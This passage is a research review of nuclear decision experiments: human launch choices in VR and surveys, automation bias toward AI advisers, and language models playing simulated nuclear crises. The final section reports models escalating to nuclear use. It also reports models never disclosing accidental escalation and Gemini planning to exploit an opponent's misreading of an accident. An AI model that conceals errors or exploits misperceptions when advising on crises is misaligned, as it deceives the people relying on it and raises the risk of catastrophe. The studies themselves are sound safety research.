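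D'Agostino (2022) describes the script in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*. An alarm sounds, and an officer takes the participant, who plays the president, to a secure room where a clock is counting down from 15 minutes. Strategic Command warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides before the clock reaches zero. It recommends three attacks, the mildest of which would cause an estimated 5 to 15 million casualties. If the participant hesitates, the voice on the line demands guidance.

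Participants could refuse all three attacks, but the menu did not list refusal as an option. The warning about the missiles was also incomplete, because a real president who let the time run out could still retaliate from submarines.

Most participants launched, but sources give different figures for how many. In a Guardian article reposted as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that most people had picked an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond. Press reports say that 90 per cent of 79 participants launched, or 71 people. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, gives two-thirds, which would be 53 of the 79. Rounding can't explain the gap, but the two figures may cover different sessions. Neither comes from a published paper. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the games and follow-up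 interviews in a data archive, with release set for December 2025, so other researchers should be able to count the launches themselves.

Weiner told the Guardian that participants felt they were deciding under uncertainty, but many launched even after a warning that the alarm might be false. In Riles's summary, Weiner argues that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect weapons instead of people. Allison made a similar argument about organisations, but these participants had no drill to follow. They may have launched because the briefing pushed them to. The voice on the line told them what they would lose by waiting, and all three recommendations were attacks.

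Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security said in a 2024 seminar announcement that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally. A high launch rate alone is weak support for that doubt, because someone who believes in deterrence might launch after careful thought. To find out how the time limit or the strike options affected the decision, researchers would have to vary them and compare launch rates.

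### How many soldiers a strike has to save

Surveys allow such comparisons because it is cheap to give thousands of people slightly different versions of a story. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults. Their team included McDermott and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command.

The scenario comes from a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who modelled it on President Truman's choice in 1945. In it, Iran has sunk an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 sailors, the number of Americans who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States has invaded and will win, but more of its troops will die first. The president could instead drop one nuclear weapon on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, and in nearly all versions no more American troops would die. Some participants read that the bomb would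 kill 100,000 civilians, and others read 2 million. The percentages below are calculated from counts in the supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*.

| Projected American deaths if the ground war continues | Prefer a strike that kills 100,000 | Prefer a strike that kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
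| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Each percentage is based on about 200 people, so differences of a few points mean little. The first row isn't quite comparable with the rest because its respondents took the survey a month later and read a story that mentioned political tension and public opposition to the war instead of troop deaths. For the smaller strike, the cleaner comparison is the rise from 20.8 per cent at 100 deaths to 50 per cent at 40,000.

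Killing twenty times as many Iranians made no clear difference to support until projected American deaths reached 20,000. Slovic and colleagues attribute this largely to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings grow much more slowly than the number of victims. If, for illustration, the felt weight of a loss were the square root of the number of deaths, 100,000 deaths would weigh about 316 and 2 million about 1,414, so twenty times as many deaths would feel only about four and a half times as bad.

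Under the same rule, saving 8,000 soldiers should feel more worthwhile if it cuts the deaths from 8,000 to none (a drop of 89) than if it cuts them from 20,000 to 12,000 (a drop of 32). The survey included both versions, and Slovic and colleagues calculated a 98 per cent probability that support was higher when the strike cut the deaths to none. That fits psychic numbing, although a strike that leaves 12,000 soldiers to die may also look like a worse solution.

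Numbing can't fully explain why the Iranian death toll mattered so little. More than 80 per cent of the people who chose the ground war both times they were asked said that feeling nuclear weapons should never be used was important to their choice. Someone with that principle will refuse a nuclear strike whether it would kill 100,000 people or 2 million, and may still feel the difference. It is more worrying that 45 of 198 people would have killed 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers.

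Support for a strike also varied with people's politics and attitudes to punishment. Slovic and colleagues gave participants a point for each of eight punitive attitudes, such as favouring the death penalty. People with five points or more were almost five times as likely to prefer a strike as those with one or none. Republicans chose the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats, but among highly punitive people the figure was 47 per cent for both parties. Slovic and colleagues conclude that punitiveness explains most of the party gap. The index can't really establish this, because it also includes questions about guns, abortion and the southern border, so people with the same score already agree on much of what divides the parties.

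Women preferred a strike more often than men whenever the story gave a number of troop deaths, and less often when it gave no number. Slovic and colleagues think women were more concerned with protecting the troops.

The pattern of support is more reliable than the exact levels. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that Sagan and Valentino had found 56 per cent support for the smaller strike and 48 per cent for the larger one with 20,000 troops at risk. These figures are about ten points higher than those Slovic and colleagues found. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) describes how other researchers have lowered support by reminding people of the laws of war or vividly describing the aftermath of a nuclear blast. Still, a scenario that several teams have reused is good evidence by the standards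 of the field. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) identified 256 relevant articles published since the Cold War and found only some progress beyond scattered, one-off studies.

### Adding a bomb to the menu

Psychologists have long argued that people often form their preferences while making a hard decision rather than bringing fixed ones to it. If so, the options offered can change what people choose. Slovic and colleagues tested this by asking all participants to choose a second time, now from three options: continue the ground war, kill 100,000 people or kill 2 million.

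| Bomb offered the first time | Chose a nuclear strike the first time | Chose either strike once both were on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Adding the deadlier bomb therefore barely changed total support, while adding the less deadly one raised it by more than 12 points. Of the 888 people who had preferred the ground war to killing 2 million, 169 now chose to kill 100,000. One of them said they hated thinking this way but found the smaller bomb "kind of like a bargain".

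Slovic and colleagues call this comparative evaluation. A toll of 100,000 deaths is hard to judge on its own but obviously better than 2 million, and people may take "better" to mean acceptable.

Scientific American and the survey's own supplement both called the change a decoy effect. A decoy is an option that makes another look good by being clearly worse. A cinema might sell a medium popcorn for $7.50 mainly to make the large look like a good deal at $8. The bigger bomb could have worked as a decoy for people who had first seen the smaller one, but only 39 of 839 ground-war supporters switched to the smaller bomb after the bigger one was added. Meanwhile, 45 people who had already chosen the smaller bomb switched to the bigger one. Many of those 45 wanted to punish Iran, so for them the bigger bomb was not a worse option.

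People who had first seen the bigger bomb chose the new option itself, which was the better of the two, so Slovic and colleagues now say that the larger shift was not a decoy effect.

Part of that shift can be explained without a bias, since a person can consistently refuse to kill 2 million people to save 20,000 soldiers but agree to kill 100,000. But everyone ended up with the same three choices, and the bomb they saw first was chosen at random. If their preferences had been fixed, final support should have been about the same in both groups. It was 32.2 per cent among those who saw the smaller bomb first and 40.0 per cent among those who saw the bigger one first. So nearly 8 of the 12 points seem to come from the order of the options, and only the remaining 4 or 5 from having a less deadly one.

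It isn't clear whether the order of the choices raised or lowered support for the smaller bomb. It may have seemed more acceptable to people who had just considered killing 2 million, or people who had already refused to kill 100,000 may have wanted to be consistent and refused again. A group that saw all three choices from the start would help to separate these explanations.

Participants' stated reasons can't settle this either. People who said it mattered that killing 100,000 was better than killing 2 million were 46 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller bomb. But they rated their reasons after choosing, so some of them may have been justifying the choice. In *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons?*, Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025) also found that people's reasoning was related to the choice they had just made.

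These results complicate the case for giving a president more options, which Colby told senators the Pentagon was doing. Among people who had first seen only the bigger bomb, adding a smaller one raised support for nuclear use by almost half. But if a randomly chosen participant's answer had decided the outcome, the average toll from a nuclear strike would have fallen from about 550,000 civilians to about 140,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how likely a first strike is to lead to others, which the scenario leaves out because Iran can't strike back with nuclear weapons.

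### When "do not launch" is on the list

The survey always offered the ground war as an alternative to a nuclear strike. The Nuclear Biscuit offered only attacks, so Weiner ran a separate survey experiment to test whether adding an explicit option not to launch changes people's choices. More people declined to launch when they had that option, she told Scientific American in 2025, including some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties.

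Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, describe the effect as large. Many people chose "no launch" when they saw that option, and most chose some form of retaliation when they didn't. Neither account gives figures, and in early 2026 the study was still an unpublished manuscript by Weiner, Slovic, Kause, Post and Kütt. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size can't be judged until the figures are published.

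Weiner thinks that people who wanted to refuse lacked the presence of mind to ask for something that wasn't on the list. That would be alarming in a president, and she wants briefings to present not launching as prominently as the strikes. But survey participants may also have assumed that they had to pick one of the listed answers, as in most surveys. A president knows that nobody can force them to choose. An experiment in which participants speak to an adviser, as in the virtual reality game, would be a better test.

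### Players who held back

Senior American officials played many wargames about possible nuclear war during the Cold War. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of these games and found that the players decided against nuclear attacks. They wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

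Pauly's work is partly a reply to the public surveys. The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* points out that the public does not make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Leaders' behaviour since 1945 supports Pauly, and Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, calls the historical answer to the question in Pauly's title "an almost unqualified no". The games are limited as evidence because officials play in front of colleagues, with their careers in mind, and face no real attack. Concern for reputation may have restrained these players more than it would restrain a president who expected to die within twenty minutes.

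*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used wargames with 580 players to test whether a country that suspects hackers could disable its nuclear command and control might fire first, while its weapons still work. In the games, fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to strike first. Schneider and colleagues were more concerned about players who were too sure of their own cyber weapons, which fits the overconfidence Friedman measured in officials. Researchers have since had language models play similar crisis games.

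### Why the answers differ

Officials who answered alone were not especially restrained, which casts doubt on one obvious explanation, that experienced people are more careful. Smetana and colleagues surveyed 103 British members of parliament and more than 800 American and British government employees in policy roles. They asked them to imagine advising the president or prime minister after Iran had attacked military bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 of their country's troops. Respondents chose between nuclear and conventional missiles.

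The briefing also included an invented opinion poll. The share of American employees likely to advise a nuclear response rose from 34 per cent when the poll showed 81 per cent of the public opposed to one, to 57 per cent when it showed 81 per cent in favour. Among the members of parliament, it rose from 19 to 35 per cent. Smetana and colleagues recruited the government employees through the same survey website that Slovic and colleagues used. Few of these employees can have been as senior as Pauly's players, but working in government clearly doesn't guarantee restraint.

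Differences between the scenarios explain more of the variation in results. Pauly's players feared nuclear retaliation, but Iran had no means of nuclear retaliation in the surveys. Some of his players also thought that conventional weapons would be more effective, whereas the briefing by Smetana and colleagues gave nuclear missiles a better chance of success. In The Nuclear Biscuit, fear of retaliation gives players little reason to hold back because enemy missiles already seem to be in the air. The same cautious person could therefore hold back in a Cold War wargame and launch in virtual reality without being inconsistent.

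Discussion probably matters as well. Schneider told The Record that she generally puts players in groups of four to six, with roles such as head of state or finance minister, and lets them talk the crisis through. Only one member of a group has to think of an option that isn't on the menu, so having more people helps, as with Bendor and Hammond's parallel teams. If five players each had an independent 30 per cent chance of thinking of one, the chance that at least one player would is about 83 per cent, though that player must also dare to contradict the head of state. In a real launch conference, the president may have only the head of Strategic Command to talk to.

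Time pressure is the hardest factor to assess. Up to half of the participants in the surveys chose a strike without a countdown, so people can favour a strike without a deadline, but a deadline may increase that support. Researchers could test this by running The Nuclear Biscuit with the same options under two different time limits, then repeating it with small groups of officials.

For now, the best guide to how a president would act depends on the kind of decision. In a war that lasts for months, a president would have advisers, conventional forces and time to argue, much as in the wargames. American presidents did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, despite heavy losses. A decision to launch on warning would be much closer to The Nuclear Biscuit, with one person choosing from a prepared list in a few minutes. The main difference is that a real president would believe the missiles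 were coming, and so could be more careful about the millions a strike might kill or more afraid of waiting.

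## Experiments on people who take advice from machines

Officers who judge whether a missile warning is real may in future have an AI system's assessment on their screens. Experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion test whether people rely too much or too little on advice from machines.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tried to measure both errors in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or under and had some university education.

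In each round, participants saw an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that it was still being tested.

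Each participant did five practice rounds and ten real ones. In the five harder rounds, one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, so Kahn and colleagues calculated error rates only from the five easier ones, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
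| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second row is about twice the first because the AI gave wrong advice in only about half of the rounds. On both measures, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

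The last row is harder to interpret. If the advice was correct in only half of the rounds, a figure of 45 per cent of all rounds would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. The figure apparently includes people whose first answer was already correct and had no reason to change it, so it doesn't measure how much either group distrusted AI.

Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the adviser deserved. The best evidence is that cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). In this experiment the description didn't predict whether the adviser or the participant was right, but participants didn't know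 that, and in real life a well-tested system usually does deserve more trust.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and teaching about AI helped, though they say they can't prove it. But in their own analysis, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the researchers had adjusted for group. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after an adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

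The public's answers came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults. They expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. If officers follow the same pattern, a short briefing on AI could make them more reliant on it than no briefing. But Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so their results show how much the AI influenced people, not how often it misled them.

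### A false warning from an AI adviser

Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey has no real or imagined consequences. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an undergraduate thesis experiment that put 113 people in a position more like that of Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a satellite warning in 1983.

Participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning signs, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the signs did not look very alarming, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike. Tao had manipulated the AI's assessments, which participants believed came from a language model trained on military data.

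| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed badly in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

The AI used the same 25 signs that participants could read, so it had no extra information to justify its alarm. Participants still struck more than three times as often with the alarm as without it.

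The size of this effect is very uncertain. With 113 participants, the percentages represent 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. The difference between the first two groups is 23 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 41. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested their response to a false warning.

Tao also points out that no group received the same warning from a human, so people may have deferred to the machine as they would to any confident adviser. The West Point results make this more plausible, because cadets changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst as to an AI.

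Tao's most useful result for training is that one earlier failure seemed to remove the effect. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites earlier research in which people who encountered errors during training later checked a system more carefully. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Experiencing a failure may work better than hearing about one, but Tao tested people within one short session, and the effect could fade over months of duty. Because the experiment ended with a false warning for everyone, it also can't show whether the people who had seen a failure were judging the evidence better or had just stopped listening to the AI, which would be dangerous in a real attack.

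### When the machine is almost always right

Tao's participants saw a system perform correctly four times, whereas a warning crew might see one do so for years. A long record of success is a good reason to trust a system, but it may also make people worse at noticing when the system fails.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Forty people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system looked for malfunctions. The system always caught the same share of malfunctions for some people, and switched between a low and a high share every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were much worse than the others at spotting what it had missed. When people had no other task, they caught the system's failures efficiently, however reliable it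 was. People therefore seem to stop checking a steady system when something else needs their attention, as it would in a crisis.

That experiment compared steady automation with variable automation, which is a slightly different question from the usual paradox that better automation makes people miss more of its errors. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the conditions of a warning centre. In it, 73 people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34 per cent of participants caught the miss, and 67 per cent caught the false alarm. People who overlooked the mistakes trusted the system more afterwards, presumably because they took the failures for successes.

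Not every experiment finds that reliability matters. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched three displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable, and spotted failures about equally well on all three. They may have formed one opinion of the whole set, since they divided their attention almost equally between the displays. The best display was also wrong one time in 20, often enough to keep people alert. The participants did worse when their workload was high.

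*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but still less than its reliability warrants. This can be true alongside the paradox it seems to contradict. Someone who overrules a 99 per cent reliable system five times in 100 relies on it too little overall, but may still accept its advice on the one occasion when it is wrong.

Better automation can also reduce the total number of errors while making each failure more likely to get through. Suppose a system fails 100 times in 10,000 events and its operators catch 80 per cent of the failures, so 20 get past them. An improved system fails only 10 times, but its operators have grown complacent and catch only 34 per cent, the rate at which participants caught the miss in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, so six or seven get past them. That would be a good result in a factory,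 but in nuclear warning, where a single uncaught failure could be catastrophic, it is an improvement only if failures really have become rarer, which is hard to verify.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis in which giving automation more of the job improved routine work but made people worse at taking over when it failed. By that logic, software that recommends a response is riskier than software that only displays the radar data.

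### Experts, deadlines and fluent machines

Professional experience may protect people less than the West Point result suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

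| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies were online workers with little reason to check the AI's answers. But the radiologists were experts doing familiar work, so lack of interest can't be the whole explanation.

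How easily people can check the advice probably matters more. A cadet can compare a wing tip with a picture, while a radiologist has to judge an ambiguous shadow. An officer looking at an unclear missile track is more like the radiologist.

Deadlines seem to increase reliance on AI, though perhaps not by much. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, a measure of how far people adopted the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a little under half a standard deviation. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven earlier studies in which time pressure made people rely more on tools, but its own short deadline was an hour, far longer than the six minutes a president might have. Other kinds of pressure may not have the same effect. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased the errors that people made by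 trusting the software.

Much less is known about how a machine's displayed confidence affects the people it advises. Kahn and colleagues varied what they said about an adviser's testing, but the adviser never displayed a confidence level, and every participant with an AI in Tao's final crisis saw the same confidence level of 67 per cent. Language models could make the problem worse because they write fluently and sound sure even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

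Written reasons may also weaken experts' advantage. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's verdict, trained tutors were wrong in 66 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 76 per cent for online participants. When the AI gave written reasons without highlighting the relevant text, the two groups did not differ significantly. These figures include mistakes that people would have made without any advice.

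### A crisis played three times

These experiments mostly test people alone, but nuclear warnings go to groups. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop at which the European Leadership Network, a think tank, tried out a prototype crisis simulation. The participants included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. In groups, they played the same nuclear crisis three times:

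- with ordinary intelligence and diplomacy only
- with deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption added
- with the same disruptions, plus AI warnings about points where bias might enter the decision.

Participants described their trust in AI as selective. They welcomed output that matched the group's view ("It confirmed what we were already thinking") and tended to set aside output that did not. The same people showed both automation bias and algorithm aversion, depending on the output.

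The workshop can't show how common this is or whether the bias warnings helped. Pogrebna and Paul report reflections but no count of decisions, and the organisers had asked participants to look for bias. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third round could have come from practice.

A workshop can still identify a problem that experiments have overlooked. Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias only when someone changed an answer. They did not count an error if a participant wrongly identified an aircraft as hostile and kept that answer after the AI wrongly agreed. In a warning centre, that agreement could be the most dangerous case, because it would look like confirmation. Researchers could study it by having the AI agree or disagree with people's first judgement at random, then asking how sure they are.

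### The experiment nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to have tested how serving nuclear personnel respond to AI advice while following their real procedures under acute stress. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but their participants were students taking a 12-minute survey. Governments may have secretly run tests closer to real conditions.

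Most recent work on AI and nuclear weapons does not test how people respond to advice from machines. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) includes an experiment on how about 1,060 members of the British public judged threats from a state with automated nuclear weapons. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, addresses AI advice to nuclear decision-makers, but relies on theory and a comparison with reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine.

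Secrecy is one obstacle to such an experiment, and the number of crews it would need is another. A trusted system's first failure can surprise a crew only once, because afterwards the crew will expect another, so each crew provides one useful observation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 10 to 30 per cent, roughly the effect Tao found, researchers would need about 62 crews with the AI and 62 without it. They would also have to keep crews from warning each other.

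## Tests of language models in simulated nuclear crises

Tao scripted the AI adviser's false alarm, so the experiment couldn't show what a real language model would recommend. Other researchers have studied this question by putting models in charge of imaginary countries or asking them what a country should do. The models often threatened nuclear attack and sometimes carried one out, but how often they did so depended heavily on the design of the test.

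### The first games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models in three starting situations, with ten games for each combination of model and situation. In each game, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. None of the models significantly reduced tensions over a game, even when the game began without a conflict.

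GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear strike, and such strikes made up at most 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models handled a simulated crisis near Taiwan that offered no nuclear options. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and three GPT models simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer, more advanced GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only 10 and 9 actions, respectively.

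The models also wrote imaginary discussions between team members, who hardly ever disagreed. Describing all the members as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their decisions. A leader who asked one of these models to simulate a debate among advisers would therefore have missed the main benefit of a real debate, the chance that an adviser objects.

### Payne's tournament

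In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three later models against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a signal, which publicly stated what it would do, and the action it actually took. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other until the next turn.

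The models chose from 30 actions and could see a description of each, but not the number assigned to it. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions was 0, and announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125. A tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited attack on a military target, was 450, and an all-out attack on the enemy's capital and cities was 1,000. The side whose action had the higher number usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

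Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that the change was accidental.

| Highest level reached, as a share of the 14 times each model led a state | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
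| Tactical use or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Of the three all-out attacks in the last row, only Gemini's was deliberate. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, but accidents turned both into all-out war. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and that his totals for each model include them. The objection is fair, because the last row would be 0 per cent for GPT-5.2 if it counted only what the model chose.

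### What the "95 per cent" counts

Many news reports said that the models used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The figure comes from Payne's statement that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games, which King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* repeats accurately. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* puts the count at 20 of 21 games. A game counts if either side reached level 450 at least once. The remaining game was apparently one that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

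The Common Dreams headline *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) is wrong. According to the LessWrong post, Payne's chart shows that at most 11 per cent of any model's actions were at the tactical level or above. The 95 per cent figure can still be right as a share of games, because an average game contained about 31 actions. If each action had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching that level, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.9³¹, or 96 per cent, of games. Actions in a crisis aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly uncommon choice can appear in nearly every game.

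Even the figure of 20 out of 21 may slightly overstate nuclear use, because two of the actions above 450 are only threats to destroy cities. Three times, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Accidents may also have pushed some actions above 450.

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), Payne's own summary, reports that opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives the same figure. In the paper, however, that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including signals. For actions at 450 or above, the main text gives 18 per cent and the appendix gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent. Opponents were therefore even less likely to back down after nuclear use than the summary suggests.

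### How deadlines changed the games

Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
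| How often GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2's median highest action | 175 | 900 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back while its opponents took territory. In a game with a deadline, a race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical strike and won. An official who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it a very cautious adviser.

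Payne suggests that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a reluctance to escalate that enough pressure could overcome, though he says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. It is also unclear how much of the change came from the deadlines, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios with higher stakes. In one, intelligence reports said that the enemy was about to launch and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders, and the briefing mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

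Payne's deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time a model had for each decision. They are more like a date by which a leader must win a war than the six minutes a president has to decide during a warning conference.

### Accidents that nobody explained

Accidents caused unintended escalation in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. The prompts invited the affected model to consider telling its opponent that the escalation was unintended, but none ever did. Some models planned to exploit the accident. After one, Gemini wrote that its opponent probably now overestimated its recklessness, and that it would use this to secure its territorial gains.

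Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. When an accident pushed Claude's action higher, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. Jervis described a similar mistake in national leaders. But blaming intent was often reasonable in these games, because Claude went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500, and in 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne quotes examples of the misreadings but does not count them, so it isn't clear how often a model considered the possibility of an accident and rejected it.

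The silence of the side that had the accident is more troubling if a model is used as an adviser. After an accident like India's 2022 missile launch, a government that asked one of these models what to do might get a clever plan for exploiting the accident instead of advice to call the other side at once.

### Why no model gave ground

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions taken. Payne found this "somewhat alarming", and suggested that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in.

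The rules of the game explain much of the models' refusal to concede. A side that chose a lower action than its opponent lost territory, a side that surrendered lost the game, and saving lives earned nothing. Several briefings also warned that backing down would encourage other challengers or drive away allies. The list of actions included no bargain like the secret trade over American missiles in Turkey in 1962, in which each side could claim to have gained something. The result shows that the models would not concede when conceding meant losing, but it does not show that they would reject a good compromise.

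### The same question five times

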